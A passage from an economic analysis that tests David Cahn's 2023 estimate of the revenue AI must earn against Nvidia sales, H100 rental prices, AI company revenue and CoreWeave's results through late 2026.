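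Even so, a chip's rent depends on the supply of newer chips as well as their quality. In May 2026, Nvidia reported that H100 rents had risen 20% since the start of the year and that customers were still making a profit on GPUs past the end of their accounting life. Stephen Balaban, who runs a GPU cloud, called lifetimes of three or five years "completely false" in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*. Both have an interest in saying so, but rising rents are hard to reconcile with Cahn's view that buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years. He correctly predicted that Nvidia would make much better chips, but he was too confident that this would make the old ones cheap.

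### Smaller revenue figures from other investors

Cahn's critics argued that he had set the required revenue too high, but others thought the revenue he assumed AI would bring in was too high. John Luttig, another venture investor, put the revenue of AI applications at under $5 billion in late 2023 and argued that it needed to grow 20 to 50 times. From $5 billion, it would have to reach $100 billion to $250 billion, a range that includes Cahn's $200 billion.

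Sequoia used a lower number in March 2024. In Sequoia Capital's *The AI opportunity* (2024), the opening talk at a conference for AI founders, Sonya Huang credited Cahn's essay and compared about $50 billion spent on Nvidia GPUs in 2023 with roughly $3 billion of generative AI revenue. "The math isn't mathing yet," she said. Huang had expected many new companies to make applications. Instead, more and more companies were training foundation models and raising very large sums, while applications were only getting started.

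The two numbers don't cover the same companies. The $50 billion includes chips bought by Microsoft, Meta and other large companies, while the $3 billion excludes the AI revenue of big technology companies and cloud providers. Cahn, by contrast, had credited nearly all of his assumed revenue to large, established companies. Like his estimate, the comparison mixes lifetime and yearly figures, and many of the chips arrived too late in 2023 to generate much revenue.

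Huang mentioned the missing companies and did not present the shortfall as proof that AI had failed. She said that cloud software had taken nearly a decade to reach $3 billion in revenue, and that Instagram did not appear until three years after the iPhone.

Writers soon dropped these qualifications. In *The unsustainability of the AI Bubble*, Bjarnason quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the AI industry had spent $50 billion on Nvidia's chips and "brought in only $3 billion in revenue," but does not mention that the revenue figure excluded the big technology companies' AI revenue. Bjarnason concludes that the industry was spending 17 times its revenue on chips alone, and that the true ratio was much worse because servers, electricity and research cost extra. Those are real costs, but including the missing revenue would lower the ratio.

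## The estimate against events, 2024 to 2026

Cahn's figure of $50 billion for chip sales was soon out of date. Nvidia (2023) reported data-center revenue of $14.51 billion, a run rate of $58 billion a year, for the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, less than six weeks after the essay. For the next quarter, Nvidia (2024) reported $18.4 billion, or almost $74 billion a year. Applied to that annual figure, Cahn's formula gives $294 billion instead of $200 billion.

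Part of the difference is networking equipment, which Nvidia includes in data-center revenue. If networking made up a fifth of the total, as it did in early 2026, GPUs alone were selling at about $46 billion a year in October and $59 billion in January. On that basis, Cahn's forecast for the end of 2023 was about 15% too low.

### Cahn's later estimates

Cahn ran the formula again in June 2024, June 2025 and July 2026. In the table below, the figures in the two middle columns are calculated backward from his totals. The last row applies the same formula to the $107.6 billion of quarterly data-center revenue that Nvidia reported in November 2026, about 93% of its total revenue.

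| Estimate | Nvidia sales per year | Total spending | Required lifetime revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Cahn, June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Cahn, June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| Cahn, July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Same formula, quarter to October 2026 | $430 billion | $861 billion | $1.7 trillion |

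Chip sales overtook the 2026 estimate as quickly as the first one. Cahn's estimate of $1.5 trillion assumes about $94 billion of data-center revenue in the last quarter of the year. Nvidia (2026) reported $89 billion for the quarter to July and passed his figure the next quarter. The company forecasts total revenue of $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If data centers still make up 93% of revenue, Cahn's formula gives about $1.8 trillion after adjusting for the extra week in that quarter.

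The totals are not quite comparable, because in 2026 Cahn used the 50% margin to cover both the product company's profit and the cloud provider's. The 2026 total would be higher if Cahn had kept the full margin for the product company and added a separate profit for the provider.

In his July 2026 post, Cahn checked the result with a second method. Forecasts put the largest cloud companies' data-center capex at around $750 billion for 2026, and doubling that also gives $1.5 trillion. He called the arithmetic "consistent and predictive across both methodologies." But the match is partly luck, because the two methods cover different spending. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the latest quarter. The capex method leaves out the smaller AI clouds and other businesses that bought the rest, but it includes Google's spending on its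 own chips, which the Nvidia method misses. Both methods estimate only what customers would have to pay, and do not predict whether they will pay it.

Google's chips may soon matter more to the result. The investment bank Evercore ISI expects Google to sell $75 billion of its TPUs to outside customers in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). With Cahn's multiplier of four, those sales would require another $300 billion of revenue.

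### Two misreadings and the $3 trillion total

The $600 billion is the revenue needed over the life of one year's GPU purchases at the 2024 rate. If the GPUs last five years, that is $120 billion a year, so news reports that gave $600 billion as the revenue needed every year were wrong. About half of the $1.5 trillion is what companies are spending, and the other half is the margin that Cahn thinks they need.

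Cahn's four totals add up to $3.14 trillion, and he put the lifetime revenue required for everything built since ChatGPT at roughly $3 trillion. He acknowledged that the sum should use sales over the past twelve months instead of run rates. The difference is large for a company growing as fast as Nvidia. Its data-center revenue in the nine months to October 2026 was about $272 billion, which requires $1.1 trillion in lifetime revenue.

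Spread over five years, the $3.14 trillion comes to $628 billion a year once all the chips are in service. So although $600 billion a year was far too high as a reading of the 2024 estimate, it is now a fair upper estimate of what the whole buildout needs.

### AI revenue since 2023

Cahn left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, off his 2023 list. Its run-rate revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to a securities filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is more than the $71 billion a year he assumed for all eleven companies on the list combined.

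Nearly all of this growth came in 2026. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $25 billion around March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). In July, Cahn repeated a rumor of $60 billion. Because of the filing, the later figure is much firmer than the rumor, but it is still a run rate and not a year's actual revenue.

In October, Anthropic told investors that it had made an adjusted profit in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*. It made a loss by the ordinary accounting measure.

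OpenAI's revenue has also far exceeded Cahn's figure of $1 billion. Cahn's 2024 sequel for Sequoia Capital cites press reports of $1.6 billion in late 2023 and $3.4 billion by June 2024. In *AI in 2026* (December 2025), Cahn expected both ChatGPT and AI coding to approach or pass $10 billion in revenue for the year.

Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $13 billion, so Cahn's assumption of $10 billion for the company was cautious. His assumption of $10 billion each for Google, Meta and Apple is harder to check, because much of their return on AI appears as advertising revenue or, in Apple's case, phone sales.

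Amazon, to which Cahn assigned no AI revenue, rents computing to Anthropic, as Google does. Adding that rent to Anthropic's revenue would count the same money twice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion of its $17 billion revenue on computing and infrastructure. If all of that went to cloud providers, adding it to Anthropic's revenue would give almost $27 billion, although customers had paid only $17 billion. Microsoft's figure has the same problem, because OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft and pays for some of it with revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions.

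AI revenue is much larger than Cahn assumed, but chip purchases have grown too. In late 2023, Nvidia's data-center business sold about $36 of equipment for every dollar of OpenAI's revenue. By October 2026, it sold about $5 for every dollar of Anthropic's revenue alone. The gap has narrowed a great deal relative to spending, but it is probably wider than ever in dollars, since Anthropic's $81 billion covers only about an eighth of the $628 billion a year.

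Much of the cloud providers' expected income also depends on growth that has not happened yet. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, an average of about $108 billion a year, which is more than its customers were paying in October 2026.

Cahn has revised his view as the numbers changed. In December 2025 he still put AI's revenue from end customers at tens of billions of dollars a year, against trillions of planned investment over five years. He expected adoption to keep rising and startups to reach $1 billion in revenue quickly, but thought anyone hoping for a sudden leap would be disappointed. In July 2026 he wrote that AI coding offered a clearer path to earning back data-center spending than had existed in 2023, and that everyone should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth.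 He also credited AI agents that can work on long tasks with speeding up capex again. Adoption did keep rising, as he had forecast, but by far more than he expected.

### The shortage ends and comes back

Cahn's prediction of a glut came true fairly quickly. By June 2024, he found that most companies could get GPUs within a reasonable time. In October 2024, Cheah described the market as oversupplied. H100 rental prices stayed low through 2025.

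Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) describes chip rents as having fallen to running costs plus a small margin, and takes this as evidence that companies were writing off their chips too slowly. Nvidia had argued that older chips would move on to less demanding work, with new buyers at each stage. Princeton CITP doubts that those buyers could absorb so many chips. It also argues that power makes the problem worse, because a data center with a fixed electricity supply earns more by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. An H100 could therefore become worthless while it still worked.

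That last claim looks wrong. Patel and Nishball put hosting at 32 cents per GPU-hour, and the H100 was renting for $2.10. The same post lists the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, at $1.35 an hour. The A100 still earned this much after five years, which suggests that a GPU's working life is longer than one to three years.

Within weeks, GPU rents were rising. SemiAnalysis attributed the new shortage mainly to AI agents, image and video generation, and freely available models. Higher memory prices made new servers more expensive, and some cloud providers delayed or canceled purchases. AI labs also renewed their contracts on older chips, which kept those chips off the market. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or similar chips left, even for an order of 64. SemiAnalysis arranges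 GPU rentals and sells price data, so it benefits from a busy market, but other measures also rose.

By September, companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were turning to the H100, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The latest price in the table below comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rows use different kinds of price, so small differences between them mean little. In mid-October, for example, completed rentals averaged $2.74 while the median advertised price was $3.53.

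| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70, later over $8 | Market rate | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | $2.85 | Rate at several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Short rentals of small amounts | Cheah |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Rental index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
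| September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rental | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price | EconoTimes |

Cahn's prediction of falling prices held for roughly two years, and a startup that waited until 2025 could rent an H100 for less than half the 2023 price. He was wrong to expect in June 2024 that Nvidia's next generation of chips would bring a "final surge" in demand. He had also expected buyers to cut back once their stockpiles were large enough, but they had not done so through October 2026, and Nvidia had raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion.

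Cahn's argument that better chips make old ones less valuable still has some force. In late November 2026, a B200, from the generation after the H100, rented for $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as an H100. The B200 does not use three times the power, so an owner with limited electricity would gain by switching. The shortage of newer chips protects the H100's value, but that protection would disappear in another glut.

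### Whether the 2023 chips paid for themselves

For a GPU's owner, the answer depends largely on whether they locked in the high rents of the first shortage with a long contract or rented the GPU out at the going market rate. The next table compares two H100s that start work in January 2024. It uses Cheah's figure of $50,000 for buying and installing each GPU and Patel and Nishball's figure of 32 cents an hour for hosting, and it leaves out interest. The market rents are round numbers based on the prices above.

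| By the end of 2026 | Three-year contract at $4 an hour | Market rent of $2 in 2024 and 2025, then $2.50, with 80% of hours rented |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | $105,100 | $45,600 |
| Hosting | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| Left to pay for the GPU | $96,700 | $37,100 |
| Cost of the GPU | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Result | $46,700 gain | $12,900 still to recover |

At $2.50 an hour, the second owner would recover the remaining $12,900 in late 2027, almost four years after the GPU went into service, if demand for the chip lasts that long. In late 2025, CoreWeave reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at only 5% below the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*. A few months later, SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some contracts running through 2028. By the end of such a contract, an H100 from 2023 would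 have been in use for about five years, close to the lifetimes cloud providers use in their accounts.

Many owners of the 2023 chips have therefore probably recovered their money or will. But a contract at $4 an hour can shift the loss from the owner to the renter. A startup that signed one in 2023 and later resold the time at $2 lost half of what it paid, at its investors' expense. This is why Cahn asked about the customer's customer, and the 2023 chips have done much worse by that test than by their owners' returns.

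The chips from 2023 had to bring in $200 billion from end customers, or $40 billion a year over five years. In June 2024, OpenAI, which had most of the industry's revenue, was taking in $3.4 billion a year. Revenue surged in 2026, but by then newer chips were doing most of the computing. Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter was more than twice the $47.5 billion it earned in the whole financial year that ended in January 2024. The 2023 chips have almost certainly not brought in $200 billion from AI products, and they probably never will, because so many newer chips now share the revenue. Some of them produced value in other ways, such as by choosing ads at Meta, but nobody outside the companies using them can say how much.

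### What the fall in AI shares measures

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, while H100 rental prices were still well above their level of a year earlier. CoreWeave's shares were about 42% below a previous high when it announced its third-quarter results in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026). SemiAnalysis had noticed the same contrast in the spring, when shares in GPU clouds were weak even though the clouds were sold out and raising prices. It thought investors still expected an eventual glut.

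A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, and most of CoreWeave's expected earnings come from chips it has bought recently or has yet to buy. The fall is therefore little evidence of whether a GPU bought in 2023 paid off, but it does suggest that investors have become more worried about the question Cahn raised, now that the sums are much larger.

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter, although its revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reported. Net interest was $846 million, or 23% of revenue, a cost that Cahn's formula leaves out. Most of that interest probably comes from newer equipment. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on capex in 2026, almost three times the revenue it expects for the year. Its customers have signed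 contracts for another $132.5 billion of computing, which would take ten years to deliver at the rate of revenue expected for 2026.
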